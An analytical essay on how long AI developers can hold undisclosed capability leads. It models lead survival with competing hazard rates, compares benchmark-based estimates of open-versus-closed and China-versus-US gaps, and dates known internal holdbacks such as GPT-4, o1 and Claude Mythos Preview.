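# How Large Undisclosed Leads in Frontier AI Capability Can Be

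## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

An undisclosed lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is a period during which a company or state has a capability that no rival has matched and that outsiders do not know about. Employees of AI companies tend to talk of leads lasting months, while some people outside the industry suspect that somebody is already years ahead. How long a lead can last matters to regulators who write rules for the models they can see, and to governments that believe they are level with a rival.

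### From training to release

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models, which learn to predict text and code from enormous collections of both and then improve by trial and error on scored tasks. Building one takes compute, the processing power supplied by many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers called weights, which together make up the finished model. Algorithmic methods are the know-how for designing the network, preparing the data and running the training. They determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A thief who copies the weights has the model, and an engineer who changes jobs takes knowledge of the methods to the new employer. Compute does not leak, because a rival has to buy, house and power its own chips.

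Developers rarely start selling a model as soon as its training ends. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes a period of months in which the developer tests the model for safety, measures what it can do and refines it. OpenAI reported spending six months on this work before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Release usually means selling access while the weights stay on the company's servers, though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

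Some models are never released. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described a model it called "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "internal" to any model that does sensitive work inside a developer, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. A developer's internal frontier is the most capable model it has, released or not.

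### Holdback, rival gap and perception gap

The phrase "secret lead" can mean three different quantities. Holdback is the time between a model's first use inside a company and its public release. The rival gap is the time the next-best developer takes to match a capability the leader already has. The perception gap is the difference between how far ahead a project is and how far ahead outsiders believe it is.

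Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, both begin using equally strong models internally in January. Birch releases its model in March, while Alder keeps testing and releases in October. Alder's holdback is nine months, but its rival gap is zero because Birch had the same capability all along. Outsiders who compared products over the summer would have placed Alder behind, and by October they would have been wrong by seven months, which is the perception gap. Someone who later learned that Alder had been using its model since January might conclude that it had been nine months ahead of the world, when it had only been ahead of the public.

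Now suppose that Alder releases its model on the first day and Birch needs eighteen months to match it. Alder has a long lead, but everyone can see it. An undisclosed lead therefore requires both a holdback and a rival gap, and it can last no longer than the shorter of the two. A leak or an announcement can end it sooner.

Much of the evidence people cite for secret leads concerns only holdback. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources discuss the internal debates at the two companies and describe unreleased models far more powerful than anything either company sells. If they are right, the public is well behind both companies, but this doesn't show that either company is well ahead of the other. That both are in this position at the same time is mild evidence against such a lead.

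### What is secret, and from whom

An existence secret is the fact that something has been achieved, and a method secret is how someone achieved it when the achievement itself is known. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen drew a closely related distinction for government secrets. He calls a secret deep when outsiders have no idea that it exists, and shallow when they know there is a secret but not what it contains. A method secret is therefore always shallow. An existence secret may be deep, but Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

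Pozen also notes that hardly any secret is deep if it is described generally enough, a problem he does not claim to solve. Everyone who follows the industry knows that AI companies have unreleased models, so nobody would be wholly surprised to hear of one. A claim about an undisclosed lead is testable only if it names the capability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help or doing the work of an AI researcher for a week.

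A company can also reveal an existence secret without releasing the model. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, outsiders learned what an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude could do. How Anthropic had trained it remained a method secret.

Once rivals know that a capability exists, the secret of how it was built is also at risk. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in copying it, because they no longer have to worry that the effort is hopeless. The historian Wellerstein (2008) recounts that scientists made a stronger argument after 1945. They said that no single "atomic secret" kept other countries from having a bomb, because the weapon rested on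 facts of nature open to scientists anywhere. Something similar seems to happen with language models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one developer jumps ahead and deploys its model at scale, and the others then work out the key advances, replicate them and close the gap. Disclosure therefore ends an undisclosed lead immediately and tends to shorten any lead that remains.

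Secrecy from the public differs from secrecy from a rival state. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed generally used "internal" to mean withheld from public or commercial release, but not necessarily from government agencies. Even so, governments have only patchy knowledge of internal systems. California's SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that it does not specify what developers must disclose about the models themselves. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist or what they can do.

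Foreign intelligence services can learn about a model before any filing discloses it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the American frontier laboratories, but this claim should carry limited weight because it comes from people pressing for much tighter security. Delaney and Acharya cite documented lapses. In 2023 a hacker with no known government ties got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A state that steals a model's weights has matched its capability, and one that learns only of the model's existence has detected it, but in either case the public may still think the lead is intact.

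### Three ways for a lead to end

An undisclosed lead ends at the earliest of three events: a rival matches the capability, someone detects it, or the holder reveals it. Detection here includes a leak by an employee against the holder's wishes. If each event has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, the probability that the lead survives to time t is

S(t) = exp(−(h1 + h2 + h3)t)

where t is the time in years since the project first had the capability. The symbol h1 is the hazard rate for a rival's match: the chance per year that a match happens, given that the lead has survived so far. In the same way h2 is the hazard rate for detection and h3 the rate for the holder's own disclosure. "Exp" is the exponential function, which turns a steady rate of loss into a shrinking chance of survival. The rates add up because any one of the events is enough. Medical statisticians use the same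 rule for patients who face several possible causes of death, and *Statistical models versus machine learning for competing risks* gives it in its general form.

The average length of the lead is one divided by the combined rate.

| Combined rate (h1 + h2 + h3), per year | Average length | Survives 6 months | Survives 1 year | Survives 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 years | 88% | 78% | 47% |
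| 0.5 | 2 years | 78% | 61% | 22% |
| 1 | 1 year | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 6 months | 37% | 14% | 0.2% |

The physicist David Robert Grimes applied this kind of formula to secrets in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He assumed that each person who knows a secret has a small, fixed chance per year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. He estimated that chance from three scandals that came out, including the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, to which he assigned 30,000 insiders and six years of secrecy. His estimates range from about 4 to about 245 in a million per person per year. For a project with 500 insiders, his formula gives a leak rate between 0.002 and 0.12 per year. Even at the higher rate, the project would have a 71 per cent chance of going three years without a leak.

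These numbers are rough. Grimes used only secrets that were eventually exposed, which biases the leak rate upwards, as he acknowledges. He also used high counts of insiders, which biases it downwards. He left out discovery by outsiders, so his estimates cover only the part of h2 that comes from leaks. They give no reason to think that leaks alone would rule out a long secret kept by a few hundred people. An AI company with several thousand staff, some of whom will go on to work for competitors, is probably more prone to leaks.

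Constant rates are a fairly strong simplification. They make the process "memoryless", meaning that a lead that has lasted two years is no more likely to end next month than one that began yesterday. But a rival that has spent a year on a problem is normally closer to solving it, so h1 should rise with time. The number of people who know the secret usually grows too, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) lets the hazard grow with the number of insiders for this reason. Bostrom suggests that leakage may also increase with the size of the lead, and that a country may be unable to keep secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. When rates change, the product of rate and time must be replaced by an integral of the rate over the whole period. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) makes this repair to Grimes's first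 paper.

Rising rates make long leads rarer than the table implies, but uncertainty about the rates makes them more likely. Suppose the combined rate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 2 per year. The chance of a three-year lead is then about 24 per cent, the average of 47 per cent at the lower rate and 0.2 per cent at the higher. Averaging the two rates before applying the formula would give only 3 per cent. Most of the probability of a very long lead comes from the possibility that the rates are much lower than one thinks, which is a reason to estimate each rate from evidence rather than settle for a plausible middle value.

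The three events also influence one another. A very large data centre may alert analysts and spur competitors in the same month. The formula still works as long as each rate describes the world as it is. Hypothetical questions, such as how long a lead would last if nobody could detect it, are harder. Setting h2 to zero answers that question only if the events are independent, and *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* warns that this assumption is unreasonable in many medical situations.

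### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the claim is that a developer can be some months ahead of everyone else without outsiders knowing. Many people who work on AI find this plausible, largely because they have watched models spend months in internal use. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 17 of them expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that selling such a system would help competitors. The shortage of compute came up in ten interviews, because chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One researcher expected companies to withhold their strongest model and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained on its outputs), partly so that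 competitors could not distil the original.

Others in the same interviews doubted that companies could afford it. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews, and a startup founder said that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and show investors growing revenue. Participants also mentioned leaks and the industry's habit of boasting. In the formula, these are reasons to expect a high h2 and a high h3. The sample is small (182 people were invited), and the question was about holdback, so even a unanimous answer would not have settled the question of the rival gap. Still, the weak form of the claim is not demanding, since a lead has an even chance of lasting six months if the combined rate is about 1.4 per year.

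The strong form of the claim holds that a project can be several years ahead without its rivals knowing. It appeals to people who believe that governments have better models than companies do, but early government use of AI does not establish such a lead. Fortune (2024) reported that a contractor, Rhombus Power, used generative AI to summarise evidence for US agencies in a 2019 operation, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, OpenAI had publicly described its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019, and ChatGPT popularised a capability that had begun to appear in the open long before. Researchers who expect AI to speed up AI research offer a more serious case for the strong form, since a developer that kept such a system to itself might secretly pull ahead of the others.

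For a three-year lead to be as likely as not, the combined rate has to stay below about 0.23 per year. This means that it would take more than four years, on average, for a rival, a spy, a journalist or the holder's own financial pressures to end the lead. Secrecy alone is not enough. If a rival would match the capability after one year on average, a project that never leaked or announced anything would still have only a 5 per cent chance of being three years ahead. The visible gaps also give little support to the strong form of the claim. *How far behind are open models?* put models with downloadable weights roughly eight to ten months behind the best closed ones on private benchmarks.

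## Measuring the leads that can be seen

Published estimates of how far followers trail the best AI models range from less than two months to 14 months. Some of this spread reflects real differences, because the gap has changed over time and varies between kinds of work, but much of it comes from how analysts convert test scores into months.

### From scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that gives an AI model a score. To express a gap in time, an analyst looks up when the leaders had the same score as the follower. But companies release models every few weeks or months, so the follower's score nearly always falls between two of the leaders' scores. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes three ways to handle this. Matching the follower to the leaders' next model above it gives a date that is too recent, which understates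 the gap, while matching it to the next model below overstates the gap. The analyst can also draw a trend line through each side's best models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, which smooths out the timing of releases but can hide a sudden jump.

A gap can also be measured backward or forward in time. The backward gap is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present capability. The forward gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Most published figures are backward gaps, because a forward gap has to be forecast.

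Many of the figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The index rests on item response theory, a method for comparing people who have sat different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability C should then score

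score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. At that pace one point is worth about 26 days.

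### Why eight points came out as four months

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points since January, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11. If models improve by 14 points a year, that gap is just under seven months, though Epoch's own estimate was four months.

Epoch compared dates instead of dividing the gap in points by the pace of progress. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was "not significantly better". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated every model's score each time, a procedure called bootstrapping. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at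 least 5 per cent of the resamples. An open model could therefore count as level with a closed model that was probably better. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central score, the average gap rose to six months.

The last day of the period shows how much the rule matters. On 28 May the best open model, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 151.6 points, and the best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4.

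| Rule | Date from which the gap runs | Gap on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the difference by 14 points a year | – | 6.6 months |
| Match to the next model below | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 7.7 months |
| Match to the next model above | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Match with a tolerance of about 3 points | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 3.7 months |

The last row assumes that the tolerance is wide enough to treat Kimi K2.6 as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more. On average, the tolerance explains about two of the nearly three months between Epoch's figure and simple division. The rest comes from counting time from the next model above and from the uneven pace of releases. Six or seven months is the better figure for judging a lead, since a rival that is not significantly worse may still not have matched the capability. Epoch also warns that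 its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their best models.

### The main measurements

Two government bodies have made their own estimates. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government. The other is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its first analysis of the gap in cyber capability (skill at finding and exploiting software flaws) in July 2026. The Decoder reports AISI's figures in *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate of the same gap, based on a cyber version of the ECI.

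| Comparison | Source and date | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind US ones | Epoch AI, data from 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, scores within one point count as equal | Average 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
| Open models behind closed ones | Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, matching with tolerance | 4 months, or 6 without the tolerance |
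| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | CAISI, May 2026 | CAISI's own set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Kimi K3 behind US models | scaling01, July 2026 | ECI, matching above and below, then trend lines | 4.4 to 5.3 months, then 6.1 |
| Open models behind closed ones, cyber only | AISI, July 2026, as reported by The Decoder | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
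| Open models behind closed ones, cyber only | Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

Comparing Chinese with American models is largely the same as comparing open with closed models, because most of the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American models are closed. The two comparisons are not identical, since Alibaba, for example, keeps some of its strongest models closed.

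The most recent estimate of the gap is larger. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, and that export controls and a crackdown on distillation are among the pressures on them.

### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI's estimate was eight months, compared with Epoch's four, but it covered only one company's model, which was not the best in China. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2 on Epoch's scale, the ECI, when it came out in April 2026. GPT-5 had passed that score in August 2025, so strict matching on the ECI puts DeepSeek's model 8.5 months behind, close to CAISI's result. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, was only five months behind by the same rule.

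The size of a gap also depends on when it is measured. It grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. scaling01 measured Kimi K3 at its release, when the gap was at its smallest, while Epoch averaged over many days.

The comparison that put open models eight to ten months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, found a gap of only four to six months on public ones. It covered 17 benchmarks and about 110 cases in which an open model reached a score that a closed model had reached earlier. The gaps probably differ because developers of open models train more heavily towards public tests. However, some private tests run open models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower their scores, which may account for part of the difference. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance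 gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, but he considers it "incredibly naive" to attribute their success to this alone.

The choice of subject can matter even more. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was level with the frontier at writing efficient code for AI chips, but behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older, on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. On the popular Artificial Analysis index, which gives more than half its weight to agents and short coding problems, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the frontier. In a joint British and American test of cyberattack ability in the same month, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

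The gap tends to look smallest when it is expressed as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported near-parity between the best American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the shortfall at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 per cent. Converting these figures into months requires knowing how fast the leaders' scores are rising. On 28 May, Kimi K2.6 scored 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI, and the leaders had taken more than six months to gain that 5 per cent.

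The estimates also differ on the trend. SemiAnalysis found that in each new era of AI, open models have taken half as long as in the previous era to match the era's first closed model. In the current era, which it dates from late 2025, they took between 4.8 and 6 months. But Epoch's average gap rose slightly between its 2025 and 2026 reports. Both can be true, because the first model of an era is easier to match than the frontier, which has advanced since. OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with 213 days in the first era. SemiAnalysis also reports that Kimi K3 may beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on its own composite score, but that its staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

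Given these differences, the best Chinese and open models were probably five to eight months behind the best released American ones for most of 2026. Figures at the low end generally come from public benchmarks or lenient matching.

### Gaps between the leading companies

An American company's rival gap usually depends on another American company. The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough calculation of these gaps. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no other company's public model scored as high until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus eleven and a half months later. Since then the gaps have been shorter. Google took 3.4 months to pass OpenAI's o1 and the same time to pass GPT-5, and Anthropic took 1.5 months to pass GPT-5.5 Pro. No rival passed OpenAI's o3 for seven months, although xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in less than three.

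A typical gap of three or four months corresponds to an h1 of three or four per year, far above the combined rate of about 0.23 per year at which a three-year lead has an even chance.

Copying cannot explain the shortest of these gaps. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, a relative of Fable 5, from 24 February 2026, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Conversions of Anthropic's own figures put Mythos Preview at about 161 points, roughly level with GPT-5.5 Pro. The two companies had been making progress in parallel, and the release dates reflect only when each chose to make its model public.

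### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 is a better test of how fast rivals can follow a new method. OpenAI built it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The model learned to write a long chain of thought before answering. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get*, date the underlying project, Q*, to November 2023 at the latest. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, so by their count the company had kept the method secret for ten months.

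Rivals had some clues before then. SemiAnalysis mentions a paper on rewarding the individual steps of a solution and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, a researcher who had worked on game-playing AI. By mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computing time to work out an answer. OpenAI's o1 added proof that the approach worked well enough to justify a large investment.

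On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, and a paper on how it trained the model. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI against 135.8 for o1-preview, so DeepSeek overtook o1-preview 4.3 months after its release. No other company in Epoch's data overtook o1-preview sooner. Google did so a day later with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

By then OpenAI had improved its own model. The full version of o1, released on 17 December 2024, scored 142.7. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 came within one point of that score 5.3 months after o1's release, and Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it in July, after a little over seven months. SemiAnalysis, using its own benchmarks and counting from the release of o1-preview, found that the updated R1 closed the gap after 8.5 months. Estimates that China took four months or more than eight to catch up with o1 may therefore describe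 the same events.

DeepSeek seems to have worked out much of the method for itself, though with a strong hint, rather than by distilling OpenAI's models. It built R1 on V3, a conventional model it had released in December with a score of 133.1, so the reasoning training added 6.6 points, or nearly six months of progress at the frontier's pace. DeepSeek's paper describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned from problems with automatically checkable answers, without first imitating worked examples. OpenAI also hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, so rivals had little to copy directly. V3 may still have absorbed text written by OpenAI's models, if only because the web was full of it.

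### Other ways to catch up

Labs can make the same discovery independently, without any contact with the leader. Buck and Anders give the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew of these laws before Google's DeepMind published them, which gave the result to everyone else. Developers of open-weight models also spread knowledge by publication, since they often describe how they trained their models.

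Information also passes between companies by word of mouth. Buck reports hearing "great gossip" about one company from friends at another, and researchers sometimes volunteer what sound to him like valuable secrets. Not everything spreads this way, though. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about training on chains of thought.

Distillation, by contrast, transfers capability but not necessarily understanding. The follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers to many prompts, and can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that the companies use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so outsiders cannot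 distil a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself.

It is unclear how much distillation has helped. scaling01 looked for its effect on the speed of progress and found that Chinese companies' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American companies' since about August to October 2025. scaling01 admits that this is weak evidence. It is easier to follow than to lead, and the index tests skills that developers can readily train for.

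Lambert thinks the emphasis on distillation overlooks another way followers keep up, which is buying training environments. Much recent training uses these environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as repairing a broken program. Leading American companies pay specialist suppliers enormous sums for new environments, and followers buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert expects Chinese companies to keep up on any benchmark for which suppliers can build a similar environment. He is less confident about newer areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where tasks are harder to score and the data are more private.

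### How much of the method is secret

Buck and Anders doubt that AI companies have much "secret sauce". Their main evidence is that open models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Buck guesses that the private information he would gain by joining a leading company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months ahead, and the company staff he asked gave a similar median estimate. His guess covers everything useful for making AI safe, including how companies behave and what their models can do. He ranks training methods as the least important part of that information, so the 2.5 months doesn't measure how far ahead those methods are.

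The evidence from open models may also understate the leaders' advantage, as Buck and Anders concede in a footnote. If followers have distilled the leaders' models, the followers' scores overstate how good their own methods are. Anthropic's case depends on this effect being large. It argues that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by harvesting American innovations, which implies that they could not easily have produced the same results alone. scaling01 likewise suspects that benchmark scores overstate Kimi K3's ability, because the model reasons less efficiently than American models.

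Rough figures for training compute suggest the opposite. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, with about one eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which scored 150. A developer with clearly inferior methods should need more compute for a given result. But the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot had five more months of published research to draw on and the chance to distil GPT-5.

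The leading companies probably have secrets that keep them months rather than years ahead. R1 is the strongest evidence, since OpenAI had tried to protect the method and the obvious route for distillation was closed. But it doesn't settle how quickly followers would catch up today, when training depends more on expensive private data and less on a single idea.

### Could policy create a lead of 12 to 24 months?

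Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. The argument starts from an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. If that estimate is right, Chinese companies ought to be further behind than they are. Anthropic says they get around the shortage by smuggling chips, renting banned chips in foreign data centres, and distilling American models. One of its examples is a criminal case over the diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

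Anthropic expects the shortage of compute to take full effect if governments close these routes. The shortage would also hold back Chinese research into better methods, because researchers need the same scarce chips to test new ideas. AI systems that do part of the research would strengthen this effect. In the favourable scenario, China would take until 2029 or 2030 to match the capabilities that American companies release in 2028.

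Anthropic responds to the objection that scarcity encourages invention by arguing that Chinese innovations have not made up for the compute shortage so far, and that better methods multiply compute without replacing it. Lambert's account of the market in training environments is a bigger problem for Anthropic's argument, because a ban on distillation would not affect that trade. SemiAnalysis found that catch-up times had halved, which is also evidence against a widening lead, although this happened while the routes that Anthropic wants to close were still open. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells the models that others distil and competes with cheaper Chinese ones.

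There is precedent for a lead of more than a year. Epoch AI found that no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release, even though GPT-4 was on sale throughout. The gap was down to about five months when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. For the gap to reach 12 months by the end of 2027, Chinese models would have to improve at about 60 per cent of the American pace after July 2026, and for it to reach 24 months by the end of 2028, at little more than a third of the American pace.

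The target is closer when the gap is measured forwards. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. That projection used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, which Epoch's later data raised to 157.3, so the gap may well be shorter. Anthropic's prediction about 2029 or 2030 is also a forward gap, so comparing it with the usual backward figures exaggerates the change it implies. The lower end of its range seems possible if enforcement is strict, but the upper end would require Chinese progress to slow far more than it has under the controls so far.

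### Leads that rivals could see

The main limit of these figures is that they all describe leads in plain view. Followers knew that the capability existed, knew roughly how good it was, and could usually buy access to the model. If the leader kept a model secret, rivals could not distill it or take its success as assurance that a method is worth pursuing. They could still learn from published research, the leader's former employees and their own experiments.

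The o1 case gives some idea of the difference. In the ten months that OpenAI kept Q* to itself, no rival released a comparable model. After OpenAI released o1-preview, DeepSeek and Google both passed it in a little over four months. Counted from November 2023, the rival gap was up to 14 months, more than three times the gap that outsiders could measure. This is an upper limit because the early version of Q* was probably weaker than o1-preview. Still, rivals would likely need longer than the visible gaps suggest to match a capability they had never heard of.

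## Estimating how far unreleased models are ahead

Comparisons of released models leave out unreleased ones. But for a few models, companies have published enough dates to show roughly how long they had the model before customers did, and for how much of that time outsiders knew about it.

### Known holdbacks

The table gives two intervals for each of six models, both starting at the first internal use or, for GPT-4, at the end of training. The first ends at disclosure, the day the developer told the public about the model or its abilities. The second ends at general release, when any paying customer could use it. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published several of the starting dates. In those cases the table uses the latest date by which the model must have existed, so the interval is a minimum.

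| Model | Start | Disclosure | General release | Start to disclosure | Start to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By 16 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | None by 28 August 2025 | At least 3 days | At least 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None, partners only | 6 weeks | No general release |
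| Claude Fable 5 | By 28 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Unknown | At least 12 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | By 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | None planned | At least 30 days | No release planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 6 August 2026 | 7 August 2026 | Within days of 3 September 2026 | At least 1 day | At least 4 weeks |

GPT-4 is probably the clearest known case of an undisclosed lead. Rumours about it circulated for months, but OpenAI did not announce what it could do until the day of its release. Microsoft revealed that day that its Bing search engine had been running an early version for five weeks, so some people had used GPT-4 before they knew it was finished. No other company's public model matched it for almost a year after that. Unless a rival had an equally strong model that it never released, OpenAI was ahead for about seven months without outsiders knowing, and the lead became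 public only because OpenAI chose to sell the model.

Since 2025, developers have tended to disclose capabilities well before releasing the models that have them. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils, sat their papers on 15 and 16 July 2025. Three days later, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved enough problems for a gold medal. At the end of August, Delaney and Acharya pointed out that customers would not get this model for months. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the unreleased model's main capability almost as soon as the company could have measured it.

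OpenAI was even quicker with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Selected organisations got access on 3 September, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The publicly visible holdback therefore lasted four weeks. The full holdback was longer by an unknown amount, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a period of restricted internal use, followed by wider use as a coding agent, without dating either.

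The length of a holdback can differ by months depending on the date it is counted from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions by then, in June and October 2024. The holdback was two to five months if he meant the first version and six to nine if he meant the second. Either holdback would be shorter if he was counting from the end of the first stage of training, because months of refinement usually follow.

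### Six weeks of Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic published the model's *System Card* (2026), an account of its abilities and risks. Anthropic reported there that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Largely for this reason, it decided against general release and gave access only to partners that maintain important software, for use in cybersecurity. The company had never before published a system card for a model it was not making generally available. The model's outside testers included government organisations, so it was probably not fully secret from governments during those six weeks.

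The lead hidden during those six weeks was much larger than six weeks of ordinary progress. Mythos Preview scores about 161 on the ECI, compared with about 154 for GPT-5.2 Pro, one of the best models on sale that winter. That gap equals nearly six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. This is an upper estimate, because slightly stronger models had gone on sale by late February. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, also describes Mythos as several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's own version of the index.

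Only two months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was roughly as capable. OpenAI must have had that model for some time before releasing it, so in March Mythos Preview was probably less than two months ahead of OpenAI, though it may have been nearly half a year ahead of publicly available models.

Work on safeguards delayed general release. On 28 May Anthropic announced "swift progress" on them and said it would sell models of this class within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). Fable 5 followed on 9 June, 15 weeks after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use.

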